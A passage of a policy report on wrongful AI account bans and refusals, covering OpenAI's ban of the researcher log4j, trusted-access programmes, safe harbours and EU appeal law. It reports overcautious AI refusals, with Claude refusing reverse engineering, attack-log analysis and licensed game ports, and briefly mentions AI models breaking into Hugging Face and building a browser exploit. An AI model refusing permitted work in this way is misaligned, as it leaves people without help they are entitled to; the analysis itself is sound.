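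The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. OpenAI closed Log4j's account for "Cyber Abuse" on 23 October, two days after Log4j published the analysis. Log4j lost about $500 in prepaid credit. They swore that they had never used OpenAI's services to look for vulnerabilities to attack or to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), and said they had only reverse engineered their own devices, on their own equipment.

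On 26 October, the OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni answered public criticism from Eric S. Raymond, a well-known open-source programmer. Gogineni called the blocks "mostly accidental", blamed "difficult decision boundaries" and wrote that "there is no prohibition against reverse engineering with codex" (quoted in Koebler, 2026, *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*). He added that OpenAI was fixing the problem.

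The account stayed closed for another eight days. On 3 November, log4j posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologised, admitted that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restored full access. The email didn't mention reverse engineering or explain the mistake.

OpenAI has not publicly explained what triggered the ban. A classifier may have mistaken the work on the television's code for an attack, or the publicity may have drawn someone's attention to the account. This is one of the clearest wrongful bans on record because log4j, despite having good reason to complain, had little reason to invent an apology. It also shows that one employee's correct reading of the rules does not reopen an account unless someone with the power to reverse bans applies it to each person affected.

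### What the companies confirmed and what users report

Other users describe similar trouble with Codex. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first report to 12 October, when someone said they had lost a four-year-old account after trying a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything. The tool directs an AI agent to extract and read a device's software, and people had used it to revive gadgets that manufacturers had abandoned. On 2 November, another developer reported a "Cyber Abuse" warning after a security review of their own code.

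Such complaints began before the tool became popular. In the forum post *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a user says their team scanned its own app for vulnerabilities, and OpenAI then closed the user's account on 21 June and rejected their appeal.

In *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*, a doctoral candidate who studies the security of language models describes being banned for "Cyber Abuse", apparently because of experiments on how models change their behaviour, for instance by becoming less sycophantic. Some hours later, a specialist at OpenAI wrote that the company had "incorrectly issued a warning" on the account. The account remained closed, and the researcher couldn't find out why. OpenAI may have treated the warning and the ban as separate decisions and withdrawn only the warning. An OpenAI employee promised on the forum to investigate.

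OpenAI has confirmed little of this. It admitted to log4j that it had made a mistake, and Gogineni's statement suggests it made others, but it has not disclosed how many accounts it wrongly closed.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, report refusals instead of bans. Koebler describes a popular Reddit post and a Discord discussion in which people say Claude no longer decompiles programs (turns them back into readable code). Anthropic has not confirmed a rule against this. Security researcher Matt Brown told Koebler's publication, 404 Media, that every such block he had seen fell into the "cyber" category. This suggests the safeguards against hacking are also blocking reverse engineering.

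According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*, Anthropic's Addy Osmani confirmed that the company had added two sentences to Claude Code's instructions to steer it away from recreating someone else's game. This separate rule was meant to prevent copyright infringement, so it is not evidence of a ban on security research.

But it did stop some legitimate work. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) describes a developer who makes digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. Claude began refusing the work in late October, and Anthropic's support bot told the developer that the rule had no exceptions. On 5 November, Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* that Claude would now offer to build an original game in the same genre. Osmani acknowledged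 that Claude Code had resisted projects "it should have just built".

The wargame developer noticed that Claude kept working normally after the rule reportedly arrived, and refused only after they asked it to check whether the rule applied to them. One commenter suggested that the project's saved history then carried the refusal into new sessions. Even an honest user's explanation of a refusal may therefore be wrong.

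There is little evidence for Koebler's conclusion that large AI companies are protecting other large companies from customers who modify their devices. OpenAI had helped a security firm break into a Samsung television in April, and it reinstated log4j after the researcher had embarrassed Samsung. The facts fit better with Brown's explanation that AI companies are under pressure not to help criminals and so set their filters strictly.

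### How to tell whether researchers are giving up

Researchers often warn of a chilling effect, in which people abandon lawful work because they fear punishment. This effect is easy to confuse with other things that stop or move research.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with Claude. According to 凤凰网, Claude often refused because it treated the attack logs as an attack. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines, which also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house. They completed the analysis, reconstructing about 17,000 of the attackers' actions.

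Brown has also moved some of his work. He says the big companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model", so he is buying hardware to run models himself. He has already used an open model to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. A student without a powerful computer might have had to drop the project.

VPNLab.io points out that the creator of Decomp.wtf, a project that helped people decompile games, closed it after objections from the decompilation community, not because of pressure from an AI company. Koebler mentions the closure alongside the new restrictions, which can make the two seem related.

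The best-known statement of researchers' fears is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The paper argued that AI companies' terms and enforcement discourage independent safety research, because researchers fear losing their accounts or being sued. More than 350 people signed an accompanying open letter. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by some of the same researchers, called for standard ways to report flaws in AI models and legal protection for the people who report them.

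The letter is good evidence that many researchers share the concern. It doesn't show how many of them gave up a study, and people who had never worried about a ban had little reason to sign. A better survey would ask a random sample of researchers which projects they had dropped in the past year, because inventing an abandoned experiment is harder than claiming to be afraid.

It is also possible to measure what people do. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American surveillance of the internet. Penney chose 48 articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, and compared monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. His method, an interrupted time series, fits an equation of this kind:

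views in month t = a + b × t + c × after + d × months since June 2013

Here "after" is 0 before the revelations and 1 afterwards. The number b is the trend before June 2013, c is the sudden jump or fall, and d is the change in the trend. Penney found an immediate fall of nearly 30% and a change from a rising trend to a falling one. Articles on less sensitive subjects did not show a comparable drop, so a general decline in Wikipedia's popularity is an unlikely explanation.

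This is fairly strong evidence that the news about surveillance scared some people away from lawful reading. But page counts can't show who stopped reading or why. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and the counts excluded visits from mobile phones, which were becoming more common.

An AI provider could do the same with its own traffic. In a hypothetical example, the number of users asking for help with reverse engineering falls from 10,000 a week to 7,000 after a widely reported ban, while the number asking for ordinary programming help falls by 5%. The provider would have expected about 9,500 users to ask about reverse engineering, so the actual number is 2,500, or 26%, lower than expected.

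Some of those 2,500 people may have left out of fear, but others may have left because the provider's software kept refusing their requests, or may have taken their work to another model, as Brown did. To find out, the provider would have to ask a sample of them. It could also look for a fall among users it had never blocked, which is more likely to come from fear. Outsiders can't run this test because only the provider has the traffic data. The available evidence therefore shows that some researchers have lost time and accounts, but not how much research has disappeared.

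### Why providers accept some lost research

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one expert test, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when a hardened browser opened a file. A criminal could do far more damage with that ability than with help writing a phishing email.

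OpenAI therefore limited advanced security work with Astra to a small group of testers at first, and said it expected the early limits to cause more friction than it wanted in the long run. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that without suitable safeguards the same abilities "could also make attackers more effective". The limits would also stop some companies and public agencies from fixing weaknesses in their systems, according to Axios.

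This is a good reason for OpenAI to refuse a stranger who wants a working attack on a popular browser. A mistaken refusal makes an honest researcher wait or work more slowly, while a correct one may prevent thousands of break-ins. The argument is much weaker for someone reading the code of his own television, and it doesn't justify closing his account, because a refusal already withholds the dangerous help.

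Strict refusals also hurt security. When they keep a defender from finding a flaw, it remains available to attackers, who may have an open model that doesn't refuse.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a provider's promise not to punish good-faith research that follows stated rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds. A legal safe harbour protects researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one protects them from losing their accounts. The Log4j case would have required the technical kind, since the problem was a closed account.

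The rules might require a researcher to use only devices and accounts that she owns or has permission to test, to stop if she comes across other people's data, and to report a dangerous flaw before publishing it. They shouldn't require her to get the manufacturer's consent for everything she publishes. Samsung, for example, would have had an obvious reason to object to log4j's findings about Samsung's data collection.

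The main advantage of a safe harbour is that it depends on what people do, so a hobbyist can qualify as easily as a professor. But it leaves out anyone who isn't allowed to have an account, such as a researcher in a country the provider doesn't support. It also does little for people who don't learn the rules exist until after they have broken one.

An impostor could exploit a provider's promise not to ban researchers by attacking a company and, when caught, claiming that he was testing its defences. The provider can make this harder by asking for evidence that existed before the account was flagged, such as a client's written permission, or by letting researchers register projects in advance. It can also keep blocking dangerous answers, so that an impostor who deceives the provider keeps his account but does not obtain the exploit.

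### Trusted access

Trusted access programmes loosen safeguards for users who have proved their identity or profession. OpenAI started one for security work in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Its two main tiers are now Daybreak Blue, for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Daybreak Red, for authorised attacks on systems.

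Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for a plan, prove their identity and own a hardware security key, a small physical device used to sign in. The key is a sensible requirement because a verified account would be valuable to a thief, but it is another expense for students. OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval to people who meet these requirements.

Blue also covers only some models. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards. OpenAI said in September that access to the first Astra for advanced security work would later expand through Blue, but so far Blue users get reduced refusals on that model only if their organisation has Red approval. An independent researcher therefore has to use weaker models than a large company's security team.

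It is also unclear when someone needs to apply. Gogineni said that Codex users are allowed to reverse engineer, but a November version of OpenAI's overview listed reverse engineering under "authorized offensive testing", next to penetration testing. A cautious customer could reasonably conclude that she needs special approval to reverse engineer her own television. OpenAI could clarify what ordinary customers may do with devices they own.

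Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, covers malware analysis and confirming that a vulnerability is real, and is open to individuals on a paid plan who can show a government photo ID. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven. Red Team Access, for offensive work, is only for organisations. A small testing firm without formal accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two testers with recognised certificates, which excludes a skilled programmer who has just started working alone.

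The strictest tier, Specialized Access, covers systems such as power grids and interbank payments. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for this tier, which may deter some foreign researchers.

An organisation's nationality and clients can also affect its access. In another version of the page from October, Anthropic listed reasons an organisation might not get access, including the legal environment where it operates, the risk that someone could compel it to share its access, and work mainly for military, intelligence or police customers. These are real risks, but an honest researcher can't reduce the first two by behaving well.

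Approval can be quick for those who do qualify. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved about three hours later. AppSec Santa thinks the early approvals favoured people with published work connected to a specific organisation. This is one observer's impression of an early group, but it fits Anthropic's own advice. Anthropic asks for links to sources it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

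Approved users still run into mistaken blocks. In an approval letter that Fintable (2026) published, Anthropic invites verified customers to report suspected false positives through a form. These reports are useful because Anthropic already knows who the users are and what work it approved.

Approval means giving up some privacy. By default, Anthropic requires its members to let it store their conversations, which may include details of a client's unfixed weaknesses. It makes an exception for some organisations already exempt from storage.

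Suppose 10,000 people apply to a programme, including 50 criminals, and the checks stop 80% of the criminals but also reject 5% of the honest applicants. The provider then approves 10 criminals and about 9,450 honest people, and turns away about 500 honest people. If access is worth $1,000 a year to each honest member, then by this rough calculation the programme does more good than harm as long as the approved criminals each do less than about $945,000 of extra damage a year on average.

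A criminal who gets slightly fewer refusals from a mid-range model probably does less damage than that. One who can use Astra to break into hospitals could do far more, so it makes sense to have stricter checks for stronger models. But the 500 rejected people have done nothing wrong, and a provider shouldn't treat a failed application as a sign of misuse.

### Exemptions for institutions

A provider can trust a university, laboratory or company to vet researchers instead of checking each one itself. Longpre and colleagues suggested that AI companies let independent bodies decide which researchers deserve protection. This would also reduce a conflict of interest, because a company that selects its own critics may favor those who are less critical.

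OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a partner programme in which approved organisations, including large security firms, already use the company's restricted models on behalf of customers, who never get direct access. Depending on the work, the safeguards can include a defined scope for each test, logs and human oversight.

Vetting researchers through their institutions suits biology better than computer security. Anthropic's verification programme changes only its cybersecurity safeguards, so a virologist who passes it will still meet the same biology blocks. An identity check would help little anyway, because it doesn't show whether her experiment is safe. Many universities have a biosafety committee that already reviews risky experiments. The committee could confirm the project, the organisms and the names of the people involved, and the provider could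 loosen its safeguards for those people until the project ended.

Few hobbyists need detailed help with dangerous viruses, so requiring affiliation with an institution such as a university would exclude few honest people. In computer security, the same rule would exclude log4j's volunteer maintainers and many independent researchers who look for flaws in their spare time. It would also exclude unaffiliated AI safety researchers, who need little more than a computer and an account.

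An impostor would have to join an approved institution, steal a member's login or corrupt someone inside. That is harder than lying to a chatbot, but if the provider stopped monitoring approved accounts, an impostor who got in would have plenty of time to misuse one. Providers may be right to block some answers that could contribute to mass deaths, even for approved laboratories.

### Blocking without punishing

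The simplest remedy is for the provider to refuse requests it considers dangerous, but not ban anyone whose work could plausibly be research until a reviewer has looked at it. Researchers wouldn't need to apply for this. If OpenAI had done this in October, log4j would have been refused some answers about a television, but wouldn't have lost an account and $500 for 11 days.

This protects students and hobbyists, who are the least likely to qualify for anything else, and the provider doesn't need to know who they are. But it doesn't give users the help they wanted. Hugging Face's staff, for example, kept their accounts but still had to find another model.

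An impostor also keeps his account and can reword his request. After several blocks, the provider can ask the user what he is working on and who owns it. Someone working on his own television can send a photograph of it showing today's date and its serial number. An impostor could fake that photograph, but he would find it harder to produce a bank's permission to test its login page.

No single remedy covers everyone. The table applies the four to some invented people, and assumes that the provider runs each one sensibly.

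| Person | Safe harbour | Trusted access | Institutional exemption | Blocking without punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester at a large security firm | Keeps her account | Gets more help, including with offensive work | Gets more help through her firm | Keeps her account but not the help |
| Hobbyist studying his own television | Keeps his account if he follows the rules | Can apply for the lowest tier | Left out | Keeps his account but not the help |
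| Student aged 17 | Protected only where minors may have accounts | Left out of OpenAI's programme | Protected if her school vouches for her | Protected only where minors may have accounts |
| University virologist | Keeps her account | Gains nothing from a programme for security work | Gets more help with an approved project | Keeps her account but not the help |
| Independent AI safety researcher | Keeps his account, even if he gets past a safeguard | Helped only if his work counts as security | Left out | Keeps his account, but blocks may spoil his experiment |
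| Researcher in an unsupported country | Left out | Left out | Left out unless the provider makes an exception | Can still lose her account because of her location |
| Attacker posing as a researcher | May talk his way out of a ban | Gets dangerous help if he passes the checks | Gets dangerous help if he steals a member's login | Gets more attempts |

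## Telling users why they were banned and hearing their appeals

The security researcher log4j regained an account after 11 days but never learned what had triggered the ban. A user who doesn't know the reason for a ban can only reply that they did nothing wrong, which a guilty user can also say. A provider therefore has to tell users what it thinks they did before it can hear their appeals properly.

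### What a usable notice contains

Suppose a company has banned the woman who asked a chatbot about her father's heart tablets. A usable notice might read as follows.

> We closed your account on 3 March because we concluded that you had asked for help killing someone, which our rule on violence forbids. We relied on the question about a lethal dose that you asked on 2 March in the conversation "Dad's tablets". Software flagged the question and closed the account. No person has read the conversation. You can appeal until 3 September, and we will answer within five working days. You can still log in to download your conversations. We have refunded the unused part of your subscription.

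She could answer this in two sentences by pointing to her earlier message about the double dose. If the notice mentioned only "activity that is not permitted", she might spend an evening searching months of conversations and still pick the wrong one.

It also helps her to know whether the ban was automated. If nobody read the conversation, she only has to ask someone to read it. If a person read it and still thought she was planning a murder, she needs new evidence, such as her father's prescription.

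A vague notice is even less useful to someone whose account a criminal has hijacked. In 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, banned six accounts belonging to Athenia Rodney, who runs JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of American slavery. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* investigation, Meta told her in its notice only that its technology had found and acted on a breach of the rules. The accusation concerned child exploitation material. Rodney searched the group's photographs for the cause and found nothing. She then remembered that Meta had warned her of suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore, although she lives in Atlanta. The date and time of the offending upload might have shown her at once that someone else had made it.

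### Whether details help abusers

The usual argument for vague ban notices is that abusers can learn from precise ones what to avoid. This is a good reason not to disclose classifier scores or the signals that connect a network of accounts. If a reseller of Claude access learned that Anthropic had linked 300 accounts through a shared payment method, the reseller would use different payment methods for the next 300.

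The risk of helping abusers evade detection is a much weaker argument against telling banned users which rule and which conversation led to the ban. A man who asked for help emptying pensioners' bank accounts already knows which conversation was the problem, while an innocent user may have no idea. He also knows from the ban itself that the company noticed. Blocked answers give him an easier way to test the classifier, because he can see immediately which wording fails without losing his account.

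A company can justifiably say less when a detailed notice could warn a suspect before the police arrive, or help an organised group whose other accounts it is still investigating. It could cite only the broad rule, record why it withheld the rest and send the full reasons once the danger has passed. It should also give the withheld evidence to whoever hears the appeal, because otherwise the user's failure to address that evidence could look like guilt.

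### What the three companies offer

OpenAI and Anthropic explain how to appeal but don't say when they will answer or whether a person will decide. The Google column below covers only Google's general US terms and its generative AI use policy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a ban | "May notify" users with details and reasons | May ban without notice under its consumer terms | Promises notice and a reason when reasonably possible, with exceptions |
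| How to appeal | Email or a message to Support | A form that users can open only after logging in | A link in the notice |
| Deadline for an answer | None | None, and replies currently take longer than normal | None in the AI policy |
| Data export | In Europe, reasonable efforts to warn users first so that they can export | Users can log in to export, but some violations restrict what they get | Not covered in the AI policy |
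| Human review of appeals | Not promised | Its Safeguards team "can further investigate" | Not promised in the AI policy |

Anthropic handles banned users' data best, since they can also delete their accounts without asking anyone. OpenAI's promise to reverse a ban after a successful appeal is weak, because the company says only that it "may reassess" its decision when someone appeals.

A dispute on OpenAI's forum shows what can go wrong without firmer rules. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (2026), Madbaron, a user in the Baltics, describes appealing straight after a ban and receiving what looked like an automatic rejection. Later that day, Madbaron says, OpenAI told users caught in a mass suspension to wait, then restored the accounts of those who hadn't appealed. Support told Madbaron that it couldn't overturn a final appeal decision or review the case again.

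A support agent signing as "Mark G." first suggested that the case needed individual review. After checking, the agent wrote that OpenAI had banned the account a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed it manually. If so, this may have been a correct ban at a confusing time. But Madbaron was sure that no human had looked at the case. OpenAI could have avoided that part of the argument by stating in the rejection who had reviewed it.

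The finality rule is a serious flaw whether or not Madbaron is innocent. If a company discovers that its software has been banning people by mistake, it should reopen the cases of those who appealed early without being asked, because they are as likely to be innocent as those who waited.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out in detail how some online services must explain and review their decisions. Their duties vary by type of service, according to the text published by the Council of the EU.

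| Article | Who has to comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | All online intermediaries | A way for users to make contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools |
| 14 | All online intermediaries | Terms that explain any automated decisions and human review, and proportionate enforcement |
| 17 | Hosting services, which store what users provide | A clear and specific statement of reasons for a suspension or ban |
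| 20 | Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public | Free complaints for at least six months, not decided solely by machine |
| 21 | Online platforms | Access to an independent body for settling disputes |
| 23 | Online platforms | A warning before suspending people who frequently provide manifestly illegal content |

An Article 17 statement must give the facts behind the decision, the rule applied, any use of automated means and the ways to challenge the decision. The user must receive it by the day the ban starts. It must be as precise as reasonably possible and detailed enough for the user to mount a challenge. The article doesn't cover deceptive bulk advertising, so spammers have no right to an explanation that might help them improve their next campaign.

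Article 17 applies only when the company objects to information the user provided. It would cover a ban for asking about poison, but probably not one for a failed payment or for opening an account in an unsupported country.

Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints. This doesn't clearly oblige them to read every conversation, so a company might try to comply by having one employee approve hundreds of automated recommendations an hour. That would defeat the purpose, because the employee would have no time to notice a mistake.

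If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to any suitable body that a national regulator has certified. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* describes these bodies as faster and cheaper than court. They charge users little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. They normally have 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Their decisions aren't binding, so the platform can keep the account closed even if the user wins.

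Article 23 requires platforms to suspend people who repeatedly provide plainly illegal content. It doesn't give users a general right to a warning or stop platforms from immediately banning someone for another serious breach of their terms. Before suspending someone under this article, the platform has to consider how much illegal content the person provided, what share of their total activity it made up, how serious it was and, where possible, what they intended. Looking at the share is sensible because three flags mean much less in 2,000 messages than in ten.

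### Which parts of a chatbot the Act covers

The DSA's categories predate ChatGPT and fit it awkwardly. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that on 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine, the first such designation for an AI chatbot. Services qualify with 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million in the six months to September.

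ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act mostly concerns risks to society rather than banned users. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, such as assessing risks to minors, elections and fundamental rights. From then on, it must also publish a short summary of its terms that includes the remedies available to users. Its risk assessment could cover wrongful bans, since they can affect freedom of expression, but the designation gives individual users no new right of appeal.

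It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it often answers without searching the web. They think it is uncertain whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

Whether ChatGPT is a hosting service or an online platform matters more for someone banned over a private conversation. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts, and that it is also partly a platform because users can build and publish their own versions of it, called custom GPTs. If they are right, Article 17 entitles a banned user to reasons for the ban. The right to complain under Article 20 is most secure for someone banned over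 a published GPT, and much less certain for someone who only used the private chat.

The companies have left partly open how far the EU's Digital Services Act applies to their bans. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ordinary ChatGPT as well as search, custom GPTs and the developer forum, but it says users can challenge only "certain" decisions under Article 20. Anthropic accepts that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the Act, but the overview of its report doesn't list them. A banned European should probably still cite Articles 17 and 20 in an appeal, because the company then has to answer the argument or give the explanation.

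OpenAI also gives EU users an AI chat interface as their official point of contact under the Act. It adds an American toll-free phone number, which may be enough to satisfy Article 12 but may not work from every European phone.

### Automated bans and the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a chatbot counts as a platform. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, describes this as a general ban with a few exceptions, including contractual necessity and explicit consent. Even under those two exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

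A company could plausibly argue that losing a chatbot isn't significant enough for someone who used it to plan dinners, but not for a freelancer who needs it to finish paid work. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had deactivated several drivers through automated decisions that seriously affected them. The court considered the role of Uber's staff little more than symbolic. An AI company could lose in the same way if its reviewers confirmed whatever the classifier flagged, though most chatbot users would find it harder to show such a serious effect than the drivers, who had lost their income.

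In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, warned that the change could make it easier to justify automated decisions about contracts. Member states dropped the amendment from their first draft and then reintroduced a milder one. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note, keeps Article 22's prohibition on automated decisions and its exceptions, but explains that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A provider could use that to defend automated bans, but a banned user would still have the right to human intervention.

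None of this is law yet, and Article 22 applies unchanged until member states and the European Parliament reach a deal. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, explains that talks can begin only once Parliament has agreed its own. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that in February.

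The package could also affect people who request their personal data to find out why a company banned them. EDRi objected to a draft clause that would let companies refuse requests made with a demonstrably "abusive intention". A request meant to expose a mistaken ban is not abusive, but a company might claim it is if the user asks for every classifier score on their account.

### What American users can rely on

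The United States has no general law like the DSA, and the First Amendment restrains only the government. Banned users mostly have to rely on their contract with the company, and Google promises more notice in its terms than OpenAI or Anthropic. Some states also give people a right to see their personal data. Californians, for example, can ask a large company what it holds about them, but the company doesn't have to reopen the account.

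Money is easier to recover than access to a banned account. Arbitration clauses usually still allow claims in small-claims courts, which handle sums like $500 in unused credits. A customer could also complain to the Federal Trade Commission or a state consumer office. Rodney complained to both, but neither complaint got her accounts back.

### Appeals that a machine decides

In March 2026, Meta announced that AI would take over more decisions about rule-breaking accounts and the appeals that follow. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that months later, Meta laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. The petition shows that many users are angry, but it doesn't measure how many bans are wrong. The group behind it also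 offers an account recovery service, so it has an interest in the subject.

Camille Hanson, who teaches English from Portugal with her husband, lost accounts with nearly a million followers that March. Meta accused her of fraud and deception, rejected her appeal after a week and refused any further review. It restored the accounts and apologised only after the *New York Times* asked about them.

The newspaper asked Meta about five accounts. 凤凰网科技 reports that Meta admitted two wrongful bans, including Hanson's, and defended a third ban as correct. Hackers had taken over the other two accounts, including Rodney's, and used them to break child safety rules. Meta said it had been right to close those two accounts, but it restored them.

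Meta's spokesman said that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations. He also said that older tools had banned all five accounts. The five cases are therefore little evidence of how well the new tools work. But the 13% figure doesn't show that machines should decide appeals.

The figure is relative, so if staff were wrong in 10% of decisions, the tools would be wrong in 8.7%. At those rates, Meta would make 100,000 mistakes if staff took a million decisions, but 174,000 if the tools took two million. The spokesman's statement also doesn't separate wrongful bans from missed violations, so the improvement could come mainly from one or the other.

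Average accuracy across all decisions is a poor guide to how well a reviewer will handle appeals, because the innocent people who appeal are those the first system has already misjudged. Suppose 1,000 wrongly banned people appeal. If staff reject 20% of their appeals, 200 people remain banned. If software tends to make the same mistakes as the system that banned them and rejects 60%, 600 remain banned, even if that software is more accurate than staff on ordinary cases.

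Software has the large advantage of answering appeals in minutes, so a provider could let it restore accounts in minor cases while requiring a person to confirm every rejection. Automatic restoration shouldn't extend to serious offences, because professional abusers would learn to write appeals that the software accepts. On a platform covered by Article 20, staff would still have to supervise the restorations.

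Paying for support doesn't necessarily let a user reach a human either. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) relays Canadian press reports about Jasmine Ault of Toronto, whose Facebook and Instagram accounts Meta closed in September. Meta rejected her appeal within minutes. She paid US$14.99 for a subscription with "enhanced support", believing it would connect her to a human, but she reached another chatbot, which closed her ticket. Meta hasn't said which rule it believes she broke, so it isn't clear whether the ban was wrong.

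### What makes an appeal seem fair

Research on fairness suggests that people care about being heard as well as winning. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley had students work towards a target set by an experimenter. Some students could comment before the experimenter chose the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did.

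This supports asking users for their side before a ban when the danger isn't urgent. It also means an appeal can make people feel better without correcting anything, so a provider shouldn't judge its appeals process by a satisfaction survey.

In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal for social media users in an online experiment. None made people see automated moderation as fairer or more trustworthy than having no appeal. Many participants used their appeals to object to automation itself or to inconsistent enforcement, which a better form of appeal can't fix.

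Explanations look more promising. *"Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?"* (Jhaver et al., 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users shortly after moderators had removed their posts. More than a third didn't understand why. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair, although moderators may have explained the clearest cases most often. The Wikipedia study described earlier is consistent with this, since blocked editors behaved better afterwards if moderators had shortened their blocks on appeal.

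These studies concern a laboratory task, deleted posts and short blocks. A user who has lost a year of work with a chatbot may care much more about recovering it than about how politely the company heard their appeal.

### Reinstatement through publicity

In 2026, Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, creator of the AI agent OpenClaw, over "suspicious" activity. TechCrunch reported that he regained his account within hours, after the suspension attracted public attention. An Anthropic engineer said the company had never banned anyone for using OpenClaw. Other banned Claude users told Tom's Hardware that they had been filling in the appeal form for months.

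Meta's users describe the same inequality. Rodney sent identity documents and wrote to Meta's employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until a newspaper asked about her, at least six months after the ban. Meanwhile, sponsors who saw her new account with 500 followers doubted that her 17-year-old organisation was genuine. Roberto Suarez, an influencer with more than 500,000 followers, recovered his Instagram account and then lost it again over alleged copyright violations. Meta restored it a second time shortly after the *New York Times* asked about it.

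These comparisons probably exaggerate the gap somewhat. Journalists choose sympathetic cases, few people hear about viral complaints that fail, and some of the users still waiting may have been rightly banned. But the fast reinstatements show that a company can review an account within hours when it wants to, so the months of waiting are due more to its priorities and staffing than to technical difficulty.

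A company should correct a mistake it learns about from a famous customer's complaint, even if other customers don't get the same attention, but it can also look for everyone else affected by that mistake. If a classifier banned Steinberger because of an unusual pattern of use, Anthropic could review other accounts that the same classifier had banned for that pattern. It could also pick 200 rejected appeals at random each month and review them as carefully as it would a complaint that had gone viral. If 30 turned out to be wrongful bans, the ordinary appeals queue would need more or better reviewers.

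### A model appeal procedure

Having people read every appeal would be expensive for a large provider, but it would take far fewer staff than having them review every ban. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months. If 4% of those users appealed and each appeal took 20 minutes, the reviews would take 152,000 hours, or about 170 people working full time. Spending ten minutes on every ban would take about 2,100 people.

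Fraudulent networks could flood the queue with appeals from thousands of accounts. The provider can reduce this by requiring users to log in to appeal, as Anthropic does, and by reviewing linked accounts together. It should still let a user show that their account doesn't belong to the network.

The deadlines should depend on how much harm a mistake in either direction would do. These are reasonable starting points.

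| Case | Answer due | Access while waiting | If the provider misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, minor or moderate harm | 5 working days | A weaker model, with the usual blocks | Full access returns until it decides |
| A whole organisation, after one member's flag | 24 hours | Everyone except the flagged member keeps access | The flagged member gets a weaker model |
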